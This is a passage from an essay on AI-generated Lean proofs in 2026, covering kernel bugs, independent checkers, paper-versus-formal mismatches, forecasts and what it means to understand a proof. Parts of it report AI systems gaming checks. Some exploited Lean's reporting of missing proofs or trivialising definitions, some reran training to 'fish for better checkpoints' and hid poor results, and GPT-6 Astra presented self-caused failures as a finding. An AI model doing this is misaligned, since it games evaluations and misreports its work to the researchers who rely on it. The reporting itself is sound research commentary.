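One critic, J. L. Nielsen, accepted that the theorem is stated correctly but called its proof empty, because a geometric condition used in the proof is defined as `True`, so everything satisfies it. Schiller confirmed this but showed that it does not make the proof empty. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is worthless if A can never hold, but here A always holds, so the theorem establishes B.

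Schiller gives an example of a proof whose intermediate step looks rigged. To prove that 2xy ≤ x² + y², define H as (x² + y²)/2. Then xy ≤ H, because (x − y)² is never negative, and doubling both sides gives the result. H was chosen to fit, and the equation defining it is trivial, but the proof is valid. Miller's case differs because the trivial part was in a definition that gave the theorem its meaning.

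Schiller also traced all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the Riemann proof mentions directly or indirectly. The proof passes the trivial condition along, but Schiller found no step that extracts information from it. The reasoning that shows the zeros lie on the line must therefore be elsewhere in the code.

### Does the proof depend on a fault in the kernel?

A kernel, like any program, can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about sequences of whole numbers. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof relied on a bug that let Lean's kernel accept a false statement. The developers had a fix an hour after another researcher isolated and reported the bug. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of a second, independently written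 checker, which had an unrelated bug.

In September the security company Trail of Bits showed that another fault in Lean could make a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear checked. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Alpöge's proof was written for version 4.33.1, so it was important to check it with other programs.

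In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, attributes the run of faults to AI models having become very good at finding them. People also began to worry that an AI system might exploit a fault in the kernel instead of writing a proof. Breitner had not seen any system do this unasked. The trick that Bodla and Yang documented comes close, although it exploited the way Lean reports missing proofs, not the kernel.

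The main defence is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people. Lean can export a proof as a plain data file, which contains no code that could interfere with the checker. Independent design matters because an alternative kernel that had copied part of the official kernel's design had the same fault in July. By December, a public collection of Lean checkers had 36 entries.

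Sutherland ran several of them on the Riemann proof on the day of its release:

| Checker | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Independent kernel written in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Kernel written in Lean | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
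| con-leche | Kernel written in Lean, with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |

Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. The joint statement the next day listed both among the checkers that had accepted the proof, along with Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers.

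Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, whereas other kernels are trustworthy because people have inspected them and used them for years. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof constructs a model in set theory for anything con-leche accepts. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

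The correctness proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, and some assumption of this sort is unavoidable because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that allows translation in both directions between set theory and a type theory like Lean's, given extra axioms for some very large infinite sets.

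Lean's official kernel also checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a fault in the kernel could in principle have let through a mistake in the proof. The proof covers con-leche's source code, but not the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers, which are very unlikely to have the same bug.

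The Riemann proof could be wrong only if it exploited faults in the official kernel, in several independent kernels, and in two kernels whose algorithms have been proved correct. The false Collatz proof relied on two faults, one of them in an outdated program. The Lean and Mathlib communities concluded that they had "full confidence" in Alpöge's proof.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

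Many AI results come with both a paper and a Lean file, and the Lean file may not follow the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, illustrate this with the statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now has a formal proof, but the written proof is still wrong.

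This happens because an AI system drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. The final version doesn't have to follow the original reasoning, and if the original contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One is in a lemma that bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of the input, F. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both arguments break F into waves and add up a bound for each frequency. The bounds shrink as the inverse cube of the frequency in the paper and as the inverse fourth power in Lean, and either rate is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The paper's lemma may well be correct, but Lean checked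 only a weaker version.

The other departure is in a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean version contains an extra quantity, which measures how sharply the velocity varies, and proves its bound with a substantially different argument.

Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own lemmas throughout and the kernel has checked them all. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper contains an error. They argue that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. This matters because mathematicians often cite a lemma from the middle of a paper, and the Lean file may not support the printed version.

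They also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in principle. They show that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Turing proved no program can answer in general. Like the complexity results about proof search, this result gives human translators no obvious advantage and concerns the worst case, so ordinary papers may be much easier. GPT-6 Astra described each discrepancy in just over three minutes when asked about the relevant parts of the Navier–Stokes paper, although Bastounis and colleagues found it very time-consuming to confirm such cases by hand.

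The Riemann proof avoids the problem because, as Torres notes, it has no written version that could differ from the Lean code. Anyone who writes one will have to show that it matches the code or have it refereed separately.

### How strong the premise about checking is

The argument from automatic checking assumes that a program can score any attempted formal proof without a person's help. The evidence strongly supports this assumption for a fixed formal statement. The referees of the Kepler conjecture could not fully certify its proof in four years, while con-leche checked a far longer proof in about three minutes. The cheating described above succeeded against incomplete checks. A scoring program that also lists the axioms and compares the theorem with a separately written statement would catch the hidden placeholders and redefined terms.

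No program can confirm that a formal statement matches what people meant. In training, a mistranslated problem usually does little harm because it can still be good practice, as it was for AlphaProof. The risk is greater when a system is allowed to write its own definitions, because it can earn a reward by making the problem trivial.

Before people can rely on a result, someone has to check that its formal statement matches the intended one. How much they have to read depends on how many new definitions the statement needs, and very little on the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis therefore takes only twenty lines of reading, while the classification of finite simple groups takes thousands. AI systems may be able to do some of this reading. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that people recheck a random sample of the comparisons to estimate how often the systems are wrong.

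The premise is therefore strongest for long-standing questions in fields that Mathlib already covers well. It is weakest for new theories, where the definitions are much of the contribution and there may be no accepted informal statement to compare them with.

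## What forecasters expected, and what the results imply for other fields

AI systems solved famous mathematical problems decades earlier than most forecasters expected. Forecasters may also be wrong about when AI will surpass people at other work, although mathematics may be an exception because few other fields have anything like a proof checker.

### The forecasts and their scores

Many of the dated forecasts come from two groups of experts. Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports more of the panel's figures. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated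 it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including some that Todd made after joining the panel in August 2025.

Some forecasts concern FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. The research organisation Epoch AI built it and interviewed four mathematicians around its launch in late 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* later compared a survey's predictions with the scores. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) collects several predictions about the Riemann hypothesis, including one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

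| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem? | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 | Todd |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Will AI solve a Millennium problem or give substantial help? | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 | AIgazine |
| Survey on AI progress in 2025 | Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% (median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
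| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Metaculus users, November 2026 | When will someone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | 2035 | November 2026 | Häggström |
| Terence Tao, October 2026 | The same | 2050 | November 2026 | Häggström |
| Richard Borcherds, late 2024 | When will AI overtake people at mathematical research? | In about ten years | Not settled | Epoch AI |

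The September date is that of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, despite the dispute over which version of the problem it solves. The AI researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late, measured from either that proof or the Riemann proof two months later. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

As recently as July, Metaculus users expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

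The mathematicians whom Epoch AI interviewed all thought that AI could in principle automate their research. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. Less than two years later, OpenAI's model was proving open conjectures from single prompts, but people still chose the conjectures, so it's debatable whether this counts as unassisted research. Tao also predicted that within about five years mathematicians would explain their proofs to an AI system that would help formalise them, and this happened much sooner.

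A few people did expect rapid progress. A commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* quotes a February 2025 scenario by the writer L Rudolf L, in which AI wins Olympiad gold and solves a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026. The scenario was right about both events but wrong that Google DeepMind would be the company to solve the problem. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting such progress in July 2025, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

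AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. The prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 was correct. The other four, that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, and become smarter than any human, were wrong. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are not a fair sample, but they fit the idea that AI progress came early in mathematics.

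### Why most forecasts were too slow

When FrontierMath began, the best models solved 2% of its problems. Yang-Hui He, who contributed problems, recalls a feeling that the benchmark would be safe for years and that machines would not get past 5%. Within months they scored between 10% and 25%, and the organisers added a harder level, Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on Tier 4.

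Todd attributes part of the error to a mistake about how such scores grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Two years later, it will be 12% if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 64% if it keeps doubling. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but someone who expects equal gains will badly underestimate how fast the score rises through the middle of the range. Todd also says that progress had sped up in 2024 and that nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

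Contest results carried over to research within about a year, but forecasters also had a sensible reason to doubt that they would, one more specific to mathematics. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Members of the expert panel who gave low probabilities argued similarly that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student an afternoon and yields to known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

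Forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. For a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the result.

Survey forecasts of distant dates also depend heavily on wording. In the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) asked some of their 352 respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions are logically similar, yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance within 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. A median of 2054 for a Millennium problem may therefore be weak evidence of what the researchers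 firmly believed.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the experts' predictions "just right" overall. However, the blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Forecasters may have overreacted to the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the betting odds on someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, and he thinks the rise was too large.

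Todd's scores also differ by subject. Forecasters expected far slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but most correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Jacob Hilton had predicted roughly this pattern.

### Hilton's case that mathematics comes first

Hilton wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* in 2025, after AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. In the post, Hilton argues that for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s, AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics, solving in hours problems that would take a mathematician ten years, but still be worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

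Hilton expected mathematics to come first because researchers have usually needed little effort to build superhuman AI once they could score results automatically with little compute. Two other ingredients seemed within reach: a way to generate varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and reliable translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, which AI systems were doing on a large scale by late 2026.

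Most jobs don't come with such a score. Hilton noted that AI's ability to run a small business was unimpressive next to its progress in mathematics. To improve AI at that kind of work, companies may have to collect feedback from long real-world projects, and Hilton thought that setting this up could plausibly cause a delay of two to five years or more. A commenter added that a failed proof does no harm and the system can try again, which is true of very little work outside mathematics.

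Hilton also extrapolated from revenue. AI companies were then earning about 0.01% of the world's economic output. If their revenue grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach about 1% in 2033. This extrapolation has proved too low. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is nearly 0.1% of world output, a level that Hilton's extrapolation does not reach until about 2029.

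Hilton's forecast also deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. One commenter thought this omission might strongly affect the forecast, because an AI system that was superhuman at anything easy to check could do much of the coding and some of the small experiments in AI research. The commenter suggested that automating all research engineering might make AI progress three times as fast, but still found Hilton's ordering plausible.

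Another commenter argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The two skills are closely related, since proofs in Lean are much like programs. But the similarity holds only for programs with an exact specification, and much of a programmer's work is finding out what the program should do. Current models are also not equally good at both. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index, but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

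### Yudkowsky's case that the methods will spread

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof. He argues, in the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. The uranium isn't yet weapons-grade, but the same process could enrich it further.

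Yudkowsky's argument concerns training methods, which a company could use again with a different test, so it could be right even if mathematical skill itself doesn't carry over to other work. Hilton expected that skill to depend more and more on specialist intuition as AI moved beyond human level, which would limit how far it transferred.

Yudkowsky also argues that AI had not merely solved famous problems that happened to suit it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later helped verify the proof, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet". Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems.

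Choosing a warning sign in advance prevents hindsight bias, but people can still choose the wrong sign. Deep Blue's success, for example, was a poor warning about other fields because the system could only play chess. The systems of 2026 are a better warning because general-purpose models produced some of the most important results.

Häggström adds that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and that AI has also advanced quickly in software engineering and cybersecurity. Some people responded to the Riemann proof by saying that the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström quotes Nate Soares's answer that, if so, much more efficient methods of building AI may also be easier to find than expected.

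Hilton and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems, because Hilton's ordering assumes that AI doesn't accelerate AI research, and Yudkowsky fears that it will. The main question between them is whether AI research can be tested the way a proof can. It partly can, since a program can measure how well a new model performs. But a training run takes far longer than checking most proofs, and its result varies by chance. A better score also doesn't show that the idea behind it is new or will work elsewhere.

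### AI on work that is harder to check

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recently published human technique that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Fable 5's produced no improvement.

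Both models hid their poor results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This would not work in Lean, because checking the same proof again always gives the same result. The test covers only one human technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Still, it shows that a numerical score in AI research is much easier to exploit than a proof-checking kernel.

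Whole research papers are harder still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that experts rejected two papers produced by AI agents, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The experts criticised badly motivated experiments, a lack of new ideas and impenetrable writing. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found none useful and concluded that no useful signal existed. The median forecast had given the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so forecasters were not too pessimistic in this case.

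Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of those standards. The researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

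The November test covered six models, including newer ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index. A model can therefore score higher than other models on ordinary benchmarks and still not meet an employer's expectations.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. The gap is real, but whether it is growing depends on the measure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks the percentage of freelance projects that AI completes at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by human evaluators. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out and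 15.8% in 2026. In percentage points, that gain is small compared with FrontierMath's. But FrontierMath scores passed through the same range in early 2025, and forecasters who found those low scores reassuring were proved wrong within two years.

This comparison shows that a low score today is weak evidence that AI will still be bad at something in two years. AI may not improve as quickly at freelance work, though, because developers could train models on mathematics with automatic scoring, while people have to judge a freelance project.

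### What success in mathematics can predict

The results in mathematics are good evidence about fields where a program can test an answer exactly and with little computation, and where failed attempts do no damage. Proving that software meets its specification is the closest case, because it uses the same tools. Hilton expected superhuman mathematics to matter most for software verification, cryptography and programming languages.

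Results in formal mathematics are a much weaker guide to progress in the experimental sciences. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) questions the claim that AI will soon "solve physics", pointing out that people supplied the mathematical problems and the history of earlier work on them. A physicist also has to find out which equations describe the world, and no proof checker can settle that. In medicine, Kapoor and colleagues expect clinical trials to delay new drugs even if AI speeds up their discovery. They think institutions could shorten that delay by finding faster ways to test drugs, but a better theorem prover would not produce those methods.

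A proof does not have to be useful, either. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that some of the ideas would be valuable once mathematicians understood them.

AI research lies somewhere between proving theorems and running a business, which makes it the hardest field to predict. It also matters most for the timing of all the others. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test with more techniques. If models start to match human papers without inflating their results, the condition behind Hilton's forecast will no longer hold, and the several-year gap between mathematics and most other work could shrink substantially.

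## What it means to understand a proof, and whether a proof must be understood

A kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians usually also want to understand the proof. Understanding a proof can mean at least four things: following each step, surveying the whole, knowing why the theorem is true, and being able to reuse the ideas. A proof may allow some of these and not others, so people who disagree about whether anyone understands a machine-made proof may mean different things by "understand".

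### Four kinds of understanding

The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product is one too, since 65 = 4² + 7². Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs that this always happens. One is a single line of algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can multiply out both sides and see that they match. That reader has followed every step and can take in the whole proof at once, but probably has no idea where the right-hand side came from.

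The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image, a − bi, gives a² + b², which is called the norm of a + bi. A sum of two squares is therefore a norm, and vice versa. Swapping i and −i throughout a correct calculation always gives another correct calculation, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Therefore, if x and y are sums of two squares, xy is too. This proof takes longer to set up, but the reader learns why the theorem is true. The reader also gains an idea to use elsewhere, because number theorists constantly study larger number systems and their symmetries.

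Henri Poincaré noticed that most people who study a proof want a guarantee that each step is correct and also want to know why the steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another". Hamami and Morris (2023) start from this remark in *Understanding in Mathematics*. As Avigad summarises their account, someone who understands a proof sees it as carrying out a sensible plan and could reconstruct that plan. Hamami and Morris add that people usually have to understand a proof before they can know why the theorem is true.

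Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities. A teacher can support the claim that a student understands a subject by listing the kinds of problem the student can solve. Kevin Buzzard described a similar test to Fortune (2026), in which people understand a result when they have grasped the idea behind it well enough to work the result out again themselves. Avigad deliberately leaves open who or what has the abilities, so a community of mathematicians or a neural network could understand a proof.

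People also understand the same concept in different ways. Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as the slope of a tangent, as a speed and as a set of rules for manipulating symbols. He writes that the differences begin to disappear when someone translates these ideas into precise definitions. A formal proof can therefore leave out much of what a mathematician hopes to learn from it.

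A proof is surveyable if a person can take it in and check it as a whole, and length is the usual obstacle. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture expands to hundreds of millions of basic inference steps. Reading 100 million steps at 1,000 an hour would take about 50 years of full-time work.

### The four-colour theorem

Surveyability became a public controversy in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour.

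Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, merging that country with one of them would give a smaller map, which four colours would be enough to colour. When the country was restored, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for it. The original map would then not need five colours, so the smallest five-colour map cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

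Mathematicians call such a pattern reducible. To complete the proof, Appel and Haken needed a list of reducible patterns, at least one of which would have to appear in the smallest five-colour map. Alfred Kempe had believed in 1879 that four patterns were enough, but his proof was wrong. Appel and Haken's list had more than a thousand, and they needed a computer to check them.

*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's story that, at an early talk, audience members over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 felt the same about a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations.

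In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof changed what "proof" means. Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians find a traditional proof convincing, can survey it, and could write it out formally.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because checking the computer's calculations by hand would take more than a lifetime.
3. People trust those calculations for empirical reasons, as they trust a scientific instrument.
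4. The proof therefore relies on an experiment. Mathematicians know the theorem only through experience, and they have to revise their concept of proof to allow for this.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. He argued that a good mathematician's complicated proof isn't a new kind of proof just because someone can't follow it, and neither is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that relying on experience was new, since anyone who does a long calculation by hand also relies on having done it correctly. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

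These replies cast doubt on the claim that an unsurveyable proof amounts to an experiment, but they do not show that anyone can survey the four-colour proof. Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" both for taking in a proof at a glance and for checking it line by line. They suggest using the philosopher O. B. Bassler's distinction, in which a proof is locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is not locally surveyable, but its strategy is simple enough to explain in a few paragraphs.

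Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, are not entirely convinced that checking the patterns is beyond human patience. They count 1,482 patterns and point out that the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. The comparison understates the work, since a single pattern can require checking many thousands of colourings.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than reliability. A standard probabilistic test can show that a large number is prime with a lower chance of error than a long written proof, yet mathematicians do not count the result as a proof. Tanswell and Berg discuss Kenny Easwaran's explanation that the steps of a proof should be enough by themselves to convince an expert. The primality test also requires the expert to trust that someone chose the test numbers properly.

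Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Later events support him. Robin Thomas, who helped simplify the proof in the 1990s, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. The proof assistant Coq checked a version of the proof in 2005, which removed any serious doubt about the result. Yet Cook (2026) writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that no proof has ever let a reader see why the theorem holds.

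Mathematicians can learn something useful from a proof even if it does not explain the theorem. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in March 2026 a team posted a new proof that is in some ways even more complicated than the earlier ones. While working on it, the team found a far more efficient way to colour maps.

### Finite simple groups and the Robbins conjecture

The human-written proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to about ten thousand journal pages, and perhaps no one person has surveyed it. According to Tanswell and Berg, even mathematicians who worked on the proof believe that it contains many errors. They accept it because they expect that experts could easily correct every error without substantial new mathematics.

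They are confident partly because somebody would probably have noticed a serious error by now. But the proof's history shows that a serious error can go unnoticed for years. Filling the gap in Gorenstein's version took far too much work for the gap to count as fixable in this sense.

Still, mathematicians understand this proof in a way that nobody understands the four-colour calculations. Specialists have read and explained the individual parts, and Yu and Jia note that people can usually summarise even enormous traditional proofs through their main lemmas and ideas. The understanding is shared across a community, so a mathematician puzzled by one part can look for an expert on it, provided such experts are still around.

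The proof of the Robbins conjecture has the opposite problem, because a person can check it line by line without being much the wiser. The conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington gave three equations from which all its laws follow. If x + y stands for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x", two of the equations state that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

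n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins suggested replacing it with a slightly simpler equation:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

In ordinary logic, Robbins's equation means that x is true exactly when "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true. The question was whether this equation, together with the two saying that order and grouping don't matter, implies all the other laws of Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not prove that it does, and Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem too.

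*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how the program EQP settled the question. In the early 1980s, Steve Winker had proved by hand that it was enough to find two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). In ordinary logic this is easy, because D can be a statement that is always false. EQP searched for about eight days and proved that Robbins's equation implies that such a pair exists.

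EQP's proof works by repeatedly substituting one equation into another. A patient reader can confirm each substitution, but the order of the steps seems arbitrary, which is what Poincaré said would leave most people dissatisfied. *The Robbins problem* (Kauffman, 2001) later rewrote the problem in a different notation and filled in the proof so that people could understand it. *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) mentions other versions that simplify or reorganise the proof. People can therefore come to understand a proof better long after a computer has found it. EQP's proof was short, however, so it is only weak evidence about proofs with millions of lines.

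### An oracle that explains nothing

In a 1999 essay, Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that correctly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement. No computer could do this, because some questions are undecidable, but the idea helps separate truth from understanding. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explains that if proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could simply make conjectures and let the machine settle them.

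Rav thought that such a machine would destroy mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Enayat argues that truth is not the only aim, since mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. A second proof may connect two fields or suggest a more general theorem.

The oracle would still be very useful. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof must contribute to understanding to be valuable, but they allow that merely knowing whether a theorem is true can help mathematicians prove other things. For example, mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the oracle confirmed the hypothesis, those theorems would no longer depend on an assumption. A mathematician could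 also use the oracle to check which changes to a theorem's conditions make it false, and so get some idea of why it holds.

The oracle could even supply formal proofs. Suppose a theorem has a Lean proof of 1,000 symbols, written in an alphabet of 100. A mathematician could ask whether such a proof exists that begins with a symbol from the first half of the alphabet, and keep halving the possibilities. Seven questions are enough to identify each symbol, so 7,000 answers would spell out the whole proof. Lean's kernel could verify it, but a mathematician who could not make sense of the proof would gain only a way to check the oracle's original answer without trusting the oracle. Similarly, an unreadable formal proof from an AI system provides excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but little else until somebody interprets it.

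### Thurston's measure of success

Thurston held that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". He compared wanting bare answers to the experience of people who get their first computer, print the first 10,000 primes, and then find they did not really want the list.

Thurston's own career gave him evidence for this. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones in respectable papers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it. Thurston blamed papers that outsiders found very hard to learn from and a system that rewards people for being the first to prove a theorem, rather than a lack of interesting questions. He had assumed his colleagues wanted answers, but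 they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves.

When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to communicate how he actually thought. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and gave many talks. The notes inspired readers, but some seminars needed three weeks to work out the details of a single section.

Those missing details were part of the reason Thurston wrote the essay. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget its context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics, using Thurston's work as an example, and he never published the proof in full. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding comes on many levels, and warned that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Thurston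 did not want to lower the standard of proof, and the two episodes support both sides. Other people stopped working on foliations even though his theorems were correct, and his brilliant ideas about three-dimensional spaces still left readers with weeks of checking.

### De Toffoli and Duede's argument

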